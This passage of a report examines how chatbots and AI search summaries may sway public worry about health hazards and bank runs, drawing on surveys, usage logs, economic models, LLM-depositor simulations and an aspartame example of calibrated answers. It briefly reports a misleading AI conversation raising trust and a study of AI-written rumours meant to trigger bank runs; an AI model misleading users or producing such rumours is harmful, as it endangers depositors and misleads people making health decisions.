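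Only 20% of respondents trust news from chatbots, about the same as for news on social media (22%) and well below news in general (37%). Trust is higher among people who use chatbots (44%) than among those who don't (17%). The Reuters Institute takes this to mean that users think chatbots perform reasonably well. But people who distrust chatbots have little reason to use them, so the gap doesn't show that experience creates trust. Trust also isn't good evidence of accuracy, since in one experiment by Costello and colleagues trust in AI rose more after a misleading conversation than after an honest one.

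### Health questions

Americans ask chatbots about health more than about news. The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that 49% of adults use chatbots, 20% use them for medical advice and 13% use them for news. Pew asked whether people ever use chatbots for news, so the 13% isn't comparable with the Reuters Institute's weekly figures.

Four months later, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) put the share who use chatbots for health at 34%, up from 20% in February. Most of the increase probably comes from the change in wording. The February survey had one item about medical advice, whereas the June survey counted anyone who picked at least one of eight reasons, such as understanding lab results. Overall chatbot use had hardly changed, at 51% (Pew Research Center, 2026).

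Other surveys fall within the same range. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) found in March that 32% of American adults had asked AI about their physical or mental health in the past year. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports a figure of about 25% from a Gallup survey in late 2025. The best evidence of growth comes from a question KFF has repeated. Its later poll (KFF, 2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly in May 2026, up from 17% in June 2024.

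Chatbots still reach fewer people than older sources. Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information* gives figures from an October 2025 Pew survey.

| Source of health information | US adults who use it at least sometimes |
| --- | --- |
| Doctors and other providers | 85% |
| People with similar health issues | 66% |
| Major health websites | 60% |
| News organisations | 46% |
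| Government health agencies | 45% |
| Social media | 36% |
| AI chatbots | 22% |

In the same survey, only 7% used chatbots for health information often or extremely often, and 18% rated the information as very or extremely accurate, according to Healthcare Dive. Nearly half rated chatbots as very convenient. Three times as many people get health information from others with the same problem as from chatbots.

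An answer that is too alarming or too calm has the most direct consequences when a person is deciding whether to get help. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 25% of adults use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. In KFF's March poll, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Many were already considering a visit, so this figure doesn't show that chatbots sent them to the doctor. Among all who had asked AI about their health, 41% gave looking something up before deciding whether to see a provider as a major reason, and 19% gave the cost of seeing one. Some of those who cited cost may have relied on the chatbot's answer alone.

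Older people are the least likely to ask chatbots about health, though flu and many other infections are most dangerous for them. In June 2026, 17% of Americans aged 65 and over used chatbots for health, compared with 44% of those under 30. A chatbot that reassured its users too much about a new respiratory virus would therefore mostly mislead people at lower risk, although they could still infect older people.

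### What the usage logs show

Company records of what people typed don't depend on memory, as surveys do. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages are about healthcare and that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users, or over 200 million people, asks about it each week. OpenAI has a commercial interest in presenting ChatGPT as useful for health, and the healthcare figures include much more than questions about hazards.

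In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) classified over 500,000 health conversations that people had with Microsoft's Copilot in January 2026. About 40% asked for general information, such as how a medicine works. Nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or conditions, and the rest included meal plans, insurance, medical forms and students' essays. A third of the symptom questions were about something new or unexpected, when people are likely to know least about how worried to be.

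One in seven of the personal questions was about someone else, such as a child or parent. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Health made up between 5.4% of conversations (Pakistan) and 11.6% (Brazil). In Nigeria, 11% of women's health conversations were about a dependent, compared with 1% of men's, but there was no such gap in India. The volunteers came from a crowdsourcing site and don't represent their countries, but the pattern suggests that counts of users understate how many people a chatbot's answers affect, since a mother who asks about a vaccine may be deciding for several children.

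Few of these conversations seem to be about public hazards. Most people who ask a chatbot about health want to know about their own medical problems rather than an outbreak. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) sorted real chatbot conversations about health by the kind of request. Questions about whether vaccines and masks are necessary or harmful were one of several themes in a leftover category that held about 10% of the data.

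That could change quickly in an emergency, but the change would be hard to see in these logs. The Copilot data cover a single month, so there is no earlier level to compare with. The donated histories run from December 2022 to February 2026 but average only about 100 health conversations per country per month, too few to reveal a week of extra questions about a virus. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have records that could show such a change. For example, a daily count of questions about hantavirus in May 2026 would show how many people turned to chatbots after the cruise ship outbreak, and how soon.

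### People who did not ask a chatbot

The Reuters Institute's 10% covers only chatbots that people open on purpose, so it leaves out people who come across an AI summary while using a search engine. In the Pew Research Center's February survey, 60% of American adults said they read such summaries, 30% said they didn't and 10% weren't sure. Since only 49% used chatbots, at least 11% of adults read AI summaries without using a chatbot. More than 60% may have read a summary, because some of the people who were unsure have presumably read one without noticing.

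AI summaries in search results also have a larger potential audience than chatbots for health questions. KFF found that 68% of adults had used a search engine for health information in the past year, about twice as many as had used AI tools. Across six countries, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that half of those who see AI summaries trust them. A third say they consistently click through to the sources, and 28% say they rarely or never do.

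These numbers may be too high for a fast-moving emergency, when fewer people may see an AI summary. The Reuters Institute notes that Google turns its summaries off for some searches, particularly about breaking news, and shows recent articles instead. But the summaries still appear for background questions related to the news. A person who searches for the latest on an outbreak might see a list of headlines, then get an AI summary when they ask how the virus spreads.

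### How large the effect could be

Suppose chatbots left each of their weekly news users 10 points more worried about some hazard on a 100-point scale. Models told to persuade people shifted beliefs and intentions by about that much in many experiments, so 10 points is a generous assumption for an ordinary answer. If all the weekly users asked about that hazard, average worry in the whole population would rise by 1 point. If one in ten of them asked, it would rise by 0.1. A search summary that added only 2 points, but reached the 60% of Americans who read such summaries, would raise average worry in the US by 1.2 points. At present, then, a small bias in search summaries could affect average worry as much as a large bias in chatbots.

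The calculation does not account for what people do after reading. The keen news readers who use chatbots most may also be the most likely to tell their friends, which would spread the effect further. A small average can also hide a large burden in one place, because a few hundred extra calls would overwhelm a service that normally takes a few hundred. Antipov (2026), in a Russian article whose headline begins "ChatGPT frightened", reports that AI has overloaded France's poison centres, and that doctors are afraid to discourage callers in case they miss a real poisoning. The headline also blames Google for being overcautious. Google's AI summaries had not reached France by March 2026, so any part they played must be recent.

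This second-hand report is a reason to check the centres' own records, but it doesn't prove that chatbots caused the calls, since parents whose child has swallowed something often phone a poison centre anyway. To find out whether chatbots played a part, the centres would need to ask callers what they had read and compare the number of harmless cases with earlier years.

### Worried people may ask more

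Surveys that link chatbot use to worry about a particular hazard are hard to find. The Pew and KFF polls mostly asked about use, trust and satisfaction. The closest evidence comes from *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (2026), a study of an online health forum. One in six patients who discussed AI there expressed feeling overwhelmed by its output, and such comments were rare before 2025. But feeling overwhelmed by a long answer differs from fearing a disease, and people who coped well had less reason to post.

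Even a large, representative survey showing that chatbot users are more worried than other people would not show that chatbots worried them. Suppose that after a chemical leak, 200 of a town's 1,000 residents are very worried. Half of the worried residents ask a chatbot about the leak, and so do a tenth of the others. The chatbot calms a quarter of the worried people who ask and frightens nobody. If nothing else changed, a survey would then find that 42% of chatbot users were very worried, compared with 12% of non-users.

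| | Asked a chatbot | Did not ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residents | 180 | 820 |
| Very worried before anyone asked | 100 (56%) | 100 (12%) |
| Very worried when the survey takes place | 75 (42%) | 100 (12%) |

The survey would find that people who used the chatbot were more than three times as likely to be very worried, even though the chatbot's only effect was to calm people. Researchers call this reverse causation, because the supposed effect, worry, leads to the supposed cause, asking the chatbot. A third factor, such as living next to the plant, could also cause both the worry and the asking, as with crime news and fear of crime.

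There is some evidence that mood brings people to chatbots. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that questions about symptoms and emotional problems make up a larger share of health conversations in the evening and at night, and earlier research found that low mood also peaks in the evening. But people also have more free time then, and clinics are closed, which could also explain the timing.

Worry can also keep people from using chatbots. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 21% of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI use chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those who are more excited. The gap probably exists because people who dislike AI avoid it, rather than because asking about lab results makes people enthusiastic about AI. These figures concern worry about AI, not illness, but if people who fear a disease also avoid reading about it, a survey could make chatbots appear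 to reduce worry when they have no effect.

Researchers could measure how worried the same people are when an outbreak begins and again two weeks later, then compare those who started equally worried but differed in whether they asked a chatbot. This would still not account for events between the two surveys, such as a neighbour falling ill, that might both worry people and prompt them to ask a chatbot. A stronger design would randomly encourage half of the panel to take their questions to a chatbot and leave the other half to their usual habits.

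## Models and simulations of financial panic

Public fear can cause a bank to fail, unlike a virus, which does not become more infectious because people fear it. Customers who expect their bank to fail withdraw their money, and enough withdrawals will make it fail. A chatbot that wrongly told people their bank was in trouble could therefore cause it to fail. Few people get their news from chatbots so far, but a bank can fail even if only a minority of its customers withdraw their money.

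### How fear can ruin a sound bank

The standard explanation of bank runs comes from a model that the economists Diamond and Dybvig published in 1983. A bank promises to repay its depositors whenever they ask, but it has lent most of their money to borrowers who will repay it over years. Suppose 100 depositors have each put in 1, and the bank keeps 20 in cash and has 80 in loans. If it holds the loans to term, they will pay 100, or 1.25 times their value. If it has to sell them today, they will bring in only 40, or half their value.

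This bank is sound, because it will eventually have 120 and owes only 100. It can pay the first 20 withdrawals from cash without loss. For each further withdrawal of 1, it must sell loans worth 2, which would have paid 2.5 later. If *w* people withdraw, where *w* is between 20 and 60, the remaining loans will pay 150 − 2.5*w* when they mature, and the bank will owe 100 − *w* to the people who waited. It can pay them in full only if *w* is at most 33.

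| Withdrawals | Loans left | Loans pay at term | Depositors who waited | Each of them gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 1 |
| 33 | 54 | 67.5 | 67 | 1 |
| 40 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 20 | 25 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

A depositor who expects 20 others to withdraw may as well stay, since staying is less trouble and usually earns some interest, but one who expects 50 others to withdraw should hurry to join them. Either expectation comes true if everyone shares it. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) explains that the model shows why runs are possible but not when one will start. Economists sometimes attribute the start to a "sunspot", an event that matters only because people think others will react to it.

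A chatbot's answer about whether a bank will fail is hard to compare with the best expert estimate. An expert can estimate what the bank's loans are worth, but the chance of failure also depends on what depositors believe, including what they have just read. A calm answer and an alarming one can therefore both be accurate. Calm is still clearly better when the bank is sound, because a run would make some people lose money unnecessarily.

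Deposit insurance guarantees that the people it covers get their money back however many others withdraw, so runs mainly endanger banks with many deposits above the insured limit.

Later models, known as global games, give each depositor slightly different information about the bank. Under certain conditions this leaves only one possible outcome, in which everyone whose information is worse than some threshold withdraws. Economists can then calculate the probability of a run. That probability depends on what depositors know and what they think others know, and chatbots could change both.

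### One answer for many depositors

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, worked out how people weigh information that everyone has against information that only they have. In their model, each person wants to respond correctly to the facts but also wants to stay close to what others do. The strength of this second motive is *r*, which lies between 0 and 1. The precision of the shared signal is *a* and that of each private signal is *b*, where a more precise signal tends to have smaller errors. People then give the shared signal a weight of

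*a* / (*a* + *b*(1 − *r*))

and give the rest of the weight to their private signal. If both signals are equally precise (*a* = *b* = 1), the shared one gets a weight of 0.5 when people don't care what others do (*r* = 0). The weight rises to 0.67 at *r* = 0.5 and to 0.8 at *r* = 0.75.

Suppose a shared source puts the danger to a bank at 40 out of 100, and your own equally reliable information puts it at 60. Your best estimate is 50. But you know that everyone else has also seen the 40, and you can only guess at their private information, so you expect their estimates to be closer to 40 than yours is. If matching them matters a lot to you (*r* = 0.75), your best response is 44. Morris and Shin call this an overreaction to public information, although everyone in the model is rational.

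Errors in a shared source matter because, unlike private errors, they don't cancel out in a large crowd. If the shared source is 10 points too low, the average response will be 5 points too low at *r* = 0 and 8 points too low at *r* = 0.75, where *r* is the weight people place on matching others. Depositors have good reason to care what others do, and many of them may consult the same model, or different models that give similar answers.

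People don't know what a chatbot has told others or whether others asked, so its answer is closer to a private signal with an error that many people share than to what Morris and Shin call a public signal. They report that the two kinds of signal have similar effects in a two-person version of their model. Still, a chatbot's answer probably influences depositors less than the same words on the evening news, which depositors know others are watching too.

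The formula also describes responses that can vary by degrees, whereas a depositor mostly either withdraws or stays. For such either-or choices, *Similarity of Information in Games* (2026) shows that giving people more similar information does not always make larger runs possible. In its example with two depositors, one increase in similarity makes a depositor with middling news think the other is less likely to have news as bad or worse, and so less likely to run.

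Morris and Shin are often cited for warning that better public information can do harm. In their model this happens only if *a* is smaller than *b*(2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*), where *a* is the precision of the public information, *b* is the precision of what people already know, and *r* is the weight they put on matching what others do. That expression is never more than *b*/8, so the public information would have to be less than an eighth as precise as what people already know. Svensson (2005), in a reply also called *Social Value of Public Information*, concluded that the model supports transparency. Most depositors know almost nothing about their bank's loans, so on this reasoning a more accurate chatbot would usually help them.

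The effect of AI is less clear when people can see what others do but not why. *AI Information Cascades* models people who choose one after another, each seeing the earlier choices. Some consult the same AI and the rest rely on their own information. Ten people leaving a bank could therefore be acting on ten separate warnings or on the same AI answer. If the AI is accurate enough, the crowd ends up wrong exactly when the AI is wrong, which would be 1% of the time for an AI with 99% accuracy. Without an AI, people whose own information is right 70% of the time would end up wrong about 16% of the time in the standard version of such a model. But at some accuracy levels between low and high, a slightly better AI makes the crowd wrong more often.

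### When a calming answer would stop a run

Suppose a rumour spreads about the bank with 100 depositors, and a chatbot correctly tells everyone who asks that the bank is sound. If 60 people ask and stay while the other 40 withdraw, the 60 get back only 0.83 each. Anyone who foresees this will withdraw too. To stop the run, at least 67 people must stay and expect one another to stay. A chatbot that reassured calm users and agreed with frightened ones could therefore fail to stop the run even if most of its answers were reassuring.

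The bank must also be solvent. If its loans paid only 0.9 times their value when they matured, the bank would have 92 to repay 100 even if nobody withdrew early. A calming answer could delay the run, but the people who believed it would lose money, because those who withdrew early would each get back their 1 and the rest would share the loss.

A fully accurate answer about the sound bank would say that it can repay everyone unless more than a third of its customers withdraw at once. This would frighten some readers, because it gives them a reason to worry about what other customers will do. Guarantees that don't depend on other customers should be more reassuring, such as deposit insurance that covers the user's full balance or a central bank's promise to lend the bank all the cash it needs. With such a guarantee, depositors don't have to guess who else has read the answer.

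### Twitter and Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served many technology start-ups and their investors. In March 2023, its customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day, according to Axios' *Twitter fueled run on Silicon Valley Bank, new paper finds* (2023). That was about a quarter of the bank's deposits. Customers had good reason to worry, because around 94% of the deposits were uninsured and the bank's long-term investments had lost value as interest rates rose. Some prominent members of the start-up community also spread their alarm on Twitter.

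Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, studied how Twitter affected other American banks at the time. Fortune (2023) reports that they analysed about 5.4 million tweets about bank stocks. The third of banks with the most exposure to Twitter before the run lost 6.6 percentage points more of their stock market value during it, and neither investment losses nor uninsured deposits explained the difference. Banks with more social media exposure also had larger withdrawals of uninsured deposits that quarter.

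The researchers measured exposure before the run, so the panic can't have produced it. But banks that people tweet about a lot may differ in other ways, such as having better-connected customers who move their money faster. The researchers also found that social media amplified the banks' existing weaknesses, which doesn't show that tweets could bring down a strong bank.

Rajan and Ruaño cite payments data showing that 22 banks had run-like withdrawals that month, mostly by a small number of large depositors. Whether a few company treasurers ask chatbots about banks may therefore matter more than how many people do so in total.

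Twitter was also well suited to starting a run, because start-up founders could see one another's alarm and expect one another to act on it. Chatbot users can't see each other's conversations, so chatbots seem less likely to start a run this way. But a chatbot that searched the web during a panic could find the alarmed posts and repeat them to people who don't use social media.

### A British test of AI-written rumours

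In February 2025, the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper published a study of whether AI-written rumours could cause bank runs. Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025) describes material such as fake news stories saying that customers' money is not safe and memes that seem to joke about a bank's security. Paid adverts could spread this material on social media.

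Tech Monitor reports that the two organisations polled 500 people in the UK about such material. After seeing it, 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% somewhat likely. From these answers, the researchers projected that 1,000 adverts could lead at least 405 people to move their money. They also projected that every £10 spent on adverts could shift up to £1 million in deposits.

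The poll measured stated intentions, which can be a poor guide to behaviour. In one of the HPV trials, for example, a chatbot raised parents' intention to vaccinate without reliably raising the number of vaccinations. Moving money is easier than getting a child vaccinated, but it still takes more effort than answering a poll. The 60.8% total is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people would say the same after reading a true story about a bank, or after reading nothing.

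The projection is even weaker because most people ignore most adverts, whereas people in a poll read what the researchers give them. The website Upworthy got clicks on about 1.4% of the headlines it showed. If 1.4% of the people who saw an advert opened the fake story, and 60.8% of those moved their money, 1,000 views would produce about nine withdrawals instead of 405. The true number could be higher because people can read a meme without clicking on it.

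The study also used AI to write rumours and did not test chatbots that answer questions. A customer who saw one of the fake stories could ask a chatbot about it and learn that it was false, or be told that it was true. OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) classifies the study as a hazard, not an incident, because no run had occurred. Since then, including in 2026, nobody appears to have documented a bank run that began with an AI-written rumour or a chatbot's answer.

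### Language models as depositors

Researchers can't start real bank runs, so some simulate them with language models acting as depositors. Rajan and Ruaño simulated three banks, based on Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic (which failed a few weeks after Silicon Valley Bank) and a typical regional bank. Each had 50 depositors, and GPT-4.1 mini decided whether each depositor would withdraw. In every round, depositors saw the bank's figures, the share of customers who had withdrawn in the previous round and posts from their contacts in a simulated social network.

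In Rajan and Ruaño's simulation, Silicon Valley Bank failed after losing 30% of its deposits and First Republic after losing 40%, while the regional bank lost 6% and survived. This matches the order of events in 2023, but Rajan and Ruaño built much of this result into the simulation. They scripted Silicon Valley Bank's decline, set it to fail at a lower level of withdrawals than the other banks, and weakened the flow of bad news to the regional bank. The figures come from a single run.

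Uninsured depositors withdrew at a rate of 81.3%, compared with 34.5% for insured ones. These rates probably count attempts to withdraw, since they are too high to fit the banks' actual losses. Uninsured depositors would be expected to withdraw more, but in theory insured depositors have no reason to run.

Rajan and Ruaño say their results fall between the predictions of two theories, but they seem to have misread one of them. In their version of the global-games model, depositors withdraw if their information about the bank falls below about 0.25, and Silicon Valley Bank is at 0.93. By that formula almost nobody should withdraw, yet Rajan and Ruaño report that the model predicts more than 99% will.

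Their results on how panic spreads from Silicon Valley Bank to First Republic are more useful. They ran the simulation 20 times for each combination of links between depositors.

| Links in the simulation | Runs in which First Republic failed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0% |
| Social network only | 5% |
| Spread of bad news between banks only | 5% |
| Customers with accounts at both banks only | 20% |
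| Shared customers and social network | 65% |
| All three | 85% |

Shared customers and a social network did far more damage together than either did alone. The rise from 65% to 85% is only four more failures in 20 runs and could be chance. Replacing the language model with a simple formula produced broadly similar results, so this finding does not depend on how well GPT-4.1 mini imitates people.

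In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) simulated banks using seven leading models as depositors. Each bank had 15 depositors, all copies of one model, who decided in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw. They couldn't communicate, and they saw only the bank's overall position in the previous round. The bank would have survived if they had kept their money in, but it failed in 77% of the simulations. With four of the seven models, it failed every time.

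The method may account for some of these failures. The models gave a probability of withdrawing instead of choosing directly whether to withdraw or stay, and the computer then drew the decision at random. A depositor who reported 5% in every round would have a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point in the 12 rounds. The researchers also made the bank viable but fragile, so the 77% doesn't show how often real banks would fail if their customers were AI agents.

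Fu and colleagues then let the depositors form coalitions whose members agreed to keep their money in the bank and could leave only after giving notice. The failure rate fell to 26%. Coalitions and other agreements worked when many depositors joined early, before withdrawals had begun to trigger more withdrawals. A calming answer from a chatbot should also work when it reaches many depositors early, since it can't bring back money that has already been withdrawn.

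*Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem in which investors decide whether to withdraw from a fund. The language models all withdrew when the fund's prospects were very poor and all stayed when they were very good. In between, copies of the same model with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so some withdrew and some stayed. This disagreement doesn't necessarily improve stability, since 40 withdrawals out of 100 are enough to cause losses in the example above.

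When each copy of the model received slightly different information about the fund, the copies' beliefs about one another became more alike, and they behaved much as global-games theory predicts. Simpler programs that learn by trial and error did worse. When the fund could default, these programs left it too often, because early losses taught them to avoid staying and they rarely tried staying again.

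### Do AI agents follow the crowd?

The best-known evidence that AI might calm financial markets comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), by Hansen and Lee, two economists at the US Federal Reserve. They repeated a 2009 experiment in which 32 financial professionals traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader could see what earlier traders had done and received a private hint that was right 70% of the time. Traders herd when they ignore their hint and copy the others.

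Hansen and Lee gave the same task to four language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The models followed their private hints in 61 to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, while the professionals followed theirs in 46 to 51%. The models traded regardless of their hint in 0 to 9% of decisions, compared with roughly 20% for people, and when the models did so, they traded against the crowd.

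The models' explanations make their avoidance of herding look less impressive. In one case, most earlier traders had bought and the price had risen to 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that a bad hint meant the asset was worth 30 on average, so it should sell. It avoided herding because it ignored the evidence from the earlier purchases. A trader who took them into account as well as the hint would have valued the asset at 83 and bought it.

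In a later version, Hansen and Lee (2026) also told the models how to maximise their profits. The models then herded in 47% of decisions, and herding was the profitable choice in 82%. A bank using AI for trading would probably give it such guidance. The models were also sensitive to presentation. When a red signal meant good news and a green one bad news, the share of decisions that followed the private hint dropped from 99% to 51%, and a quarter of all decisions were plain errors.

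Liu, who discussed *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* at a conference, pointed out that almost all of an AI's information is public, so it is unclear what would count as a private hint outside the laboratory. Hansen and Lee also left aside the possibility that many investors rely on the same model. Each of their traders got a separate hint, but a thousand people who ask one chatbot about a bank may all get the same one.

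People also follow others for a different reason in a bank run than in this experiment. A trader copies others because they may know something, but a depositor may have to follow others who are completely wrong about the bank, because their withdrawals use up its cash. A model that ignored what others did would help steady a run early on, but it could leave its user with nothing later.

In other settings, the same models do follow the crowd. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* reports that language models in a group adopted the most popular view even with no objective information about which option was better. According to ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, two models that were also in Hansen and Lee's study could reach agreement in groups, Llama 3 70B in groups of up to about 30 and Claude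 3.5 Sonnet in groups of 1,000, the largest tested. So the claim that AI herds less than people holds for one trading task with models from 2024 and early 2025, and it doesn't extend to bank runs.

### How well simulated depositors represent people

Rajan and Ruaño compared their simulated depositors with people in one laboratory experiment, reported in *Bank choice, bank runs, and coordination in the presence of two banks*. The participants coordinated well when the risk was low or medium but not when it was high. GPT-4.1 mini also withdrew early mostly when the risk was high, but its choices varied less than people's.

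That lack of variety could matter a lot. Suppose 15 of the 100 depositors withdraw their money for ordinary reasons, and everyone else would withdraw only after seeing 33 others do so. The withdrawals stop at 15. But if 19 of the others are more nervous and would withdraw after seeing 15 people do so, the total reaches 34 and everyone else follows. A simulation that modeled the average depositor accurately but left out the nervous ones would miss the run.

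Simulated investors can react in the opposite way to people. Garcia (2026) notes that people tend to buy more of a stock when it suddenly gets a lot of attention, but in an experiment with language models, viral attention cut demand by 45%. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders' stated expectations match their trades more closely than people's do. A simulated depositor who expresses worry may therefore be more likely to withdraw money than an equally worried real one.

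*Bank Run, Interrupted* handles this problem more carefully. It gives language models the demographic traits of a representative population, shows them a viral post about a bank in trouble and tests which messages, such as an email or text from the bank, make their answers calmer. It also compares the models' answers with people's. According to the online appendix, respondents were asked to say yes or no to whether they would withdraw their money in an imagined run. Agreement on that question therefore shows that models can predict what people say they would do, which is also what the British poll measured.

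A message that calms depositors simulated by language models might have little effect on real ones. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that language models respond far more strongly than people to weak cues.

Simulated depositors are useful for exploring how a panic might spread and for choosing which messages to test on people, but their withdrawal rates are not forecasts. The rates will become more informative if people start letting AI agents move their money, the use Fu and colleagues had in mind, because the simulation would then test the same kind of system that makes the real decision.

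### What financial authorities say

Financial authorities have warned for several years that firms using similar AI could all act alike. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Finadium's *FSB calls for review of existing regs as AI adoption accelerates* summarises the FSB's 2024 report, which listed correlated market behaviour among the main risks of AI and added that generative AI could increase disinformation in financial markets. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) notes that analyses by the OECD and the Bank for International Settlements raise the same concern about correlation.

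In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (2026) proposed 12 practices for the responsible use of AI by financial institutions, which it has since finalised. Andrew Bailey, the board's chair and governor of the Bank of England, issued a further warning in August about the most advanced models, in *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). The practices are for firms that adopt AI. They do not cover customers who ask a general chatbot whether a bank is safe, even though Silicon Valley Bank fell because of its customers' decisions.

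*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that AI agents can come to act alike by responding to one another, so having people and firms use different models would not be enough to prevent correlated advice. In a bank run, three different chatbots could all find the same report that customers were withdrawing their money and accurately pass it on. Their users could then add to the withdrawals in the next report.

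## Ways to make chatbots communicate risk in proportion to the evidence

A chatbot can leave someone much too worried or much too calm even if everything it says is accurate. In July 2023, two international bodies published findings on aspartame, a sweetener in diet drinks, that could easily lead to either mistake. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), classified aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". The Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which advises the WHO and the UN's food agency, kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 mg per kg of body weight.

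For a 70 kg adult, that limit is 2,800 mg a day. A can of diet drink contains 200 or 300 mg. According to IARC and JECFA's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023), they would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed the limit, assuming they got no aspartame from other food.

### Three answers from the same facts

Suppose a 70 kg woman who drinks two cans of diet cola a day asks a chatbot whether she should stop. An alarming answer might be:

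*There is good reason to be concerned. The World Health Organization's cancer agency has classified aspartame as possibly carcinogenic to humans, after reviewing evidence on liver cancer. Besides your cola, it is in chewing gum, yogurt, toothpaste and chewable vitamins. One in six people dies of cancer, and scientists are calling for more research. The safest choice is to stop.*

A dismissive answer might be:

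*No, you're fine. International experts reviewed the research in 2023 and confirmed that aspartame is safe. You would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans a day to go over the limit. The cancer story was about a technical label that has nothing to do with your actual risk.*

A calibrated answer needs more room:

*You don't need to stop because of the cancer reports. Two cans a day is well below the limit that international food safety experts consider safe, which is about 9 to 14 cans for someone who weighs 70 kg and gets no aspartame from other food. They reviewed that limit in July 2023 and kept it. At the same time, the World Health Organization's cancer agency called aspartame "possibly carcinogenic", because there was limited evidence of a link with liver cancer. That label describes how strong the evidence is that aspartame can cause cancer at all. It does not describe how likely cancer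 is at the amount you drink, and nobody has a reliable figure for that. Both groups want better studies, so this advice could change. If you would rather be cautious, replace some of the cola with water.*

Every fact in the alarming answer comes from the press release, including the cancer death rate, which has nothing to do with aspartame but adds dread. The answer leaves out how much aspartame is too much, and the word "limited" before "evidence". Its closing advice does not account for what the woman would drink instead, and she might be no better off if she went back to sugared cola.

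The dismissive answer includes the number of cans but shortens "safe within this limit" to "safe". That matters if she passes the answer on to someone smaller, because a 20 kg child reaches the limit at 800 mg, or about three to four cans. The answer also leaves out that both groups found the evidence thin, so a new study next year would come as a shock.

The calibrated answer begins with her two cans and then explains the label that worried her. It leaves out some things, including that people with phenylketonuria, a rare inherited disorder, have to avoid aspartame, but an adult who has the disorder almost certainly knows this.

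### Hazard and exposure

IARC and JECFA answered different questions about aspartame, which is the only reason they seem to contradict each other. IARC asked whether aspartame is a hazard, meaning whether it can cause cancer under any conditions. JECFA asked how likely harm is at the amounts people consume. IARC placed aspartame in Group 2B, the third of four levels. IARC and JECFA explain that these levels rank the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk.

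People have confused the strength of the evidence that something is harmful with how harmful it is. In 2015, IARC put processed meat in Group 1, its highest category, which also contains tobacco. The evidence that each causes cancer is strong, but a ham sandwich is less dangerous than a packet of cigarettes. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) attributes the widespread alarm that followed largely to IARC's failure to make this distinction clear. This is an interpretation of one scare, not an experimental result, but it suggests that chatbots should never mention a hazard category without the dose.

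Drawing the distinction also keeps a chatbot from inventing a dispute among experts, which could make the risk seem larger. JECFA called the evidence of a link with cancer in people "not convincing", and IARC uses Group 2B for human evidence that is limited but not convincing, so the summary "WHO agencies clash over sweetener" would be easy to write but misleading.

### Numbers people can use

Gigerenzer's remedy for scares like the one over the contraceptive pill is to give absolute risks. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* tested this with a real story on the BBC News website. Readers who saw only a relative risk were right about the absolute risk on average, and most said the story was interesting and easy to understand. Relative figures may therefore mislead readers as a group less than critics assume, but most individuals can be far off even when the average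 is right, and people act on their own estimates. Giving the absolute risk removes the need to guess. According to the study, guesses could all err in the same direction if a misconception is common or the subject is distressing, such as a childhood disease.

Percentages can also mislead people about medical test results. Suppose 10 in 1,000 people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive and hears these percentages may think they almost certainly have the disease. Natural frequencies, which are counts of people, make the actual risk easier to see. Of 1,000 people, 9 of the 10 with the disease test positive, and so do about 50 of the 990 without it. Only 9 of these 59 people, or about 15%, have the disease.

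*Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* supports this format for a single test but found that odds work better for several tests in a row. In the example, the odds of having the disease start at 10 to 990. A positive result is 18 times as likely in an ill person as in a healthy one (90% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds by 18. A second positive result from an independent, equally accurate test multiplies them by 18 again, to about 3.3 to 1, or a 77% chance. A chatbot could calculate with odds and still tell the user "about 77 in 100 people with your results have the disease".

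A chatbot can't give an absolute risk when researchers have no estimate of one. For example, they have no convincing evidence that aspartame causes any cancers. A chatbot can still express the aspartame intake limit as a number of cans, a measure of exposure that people can compare with what they drink.

### Uncertainty in numbers and in words

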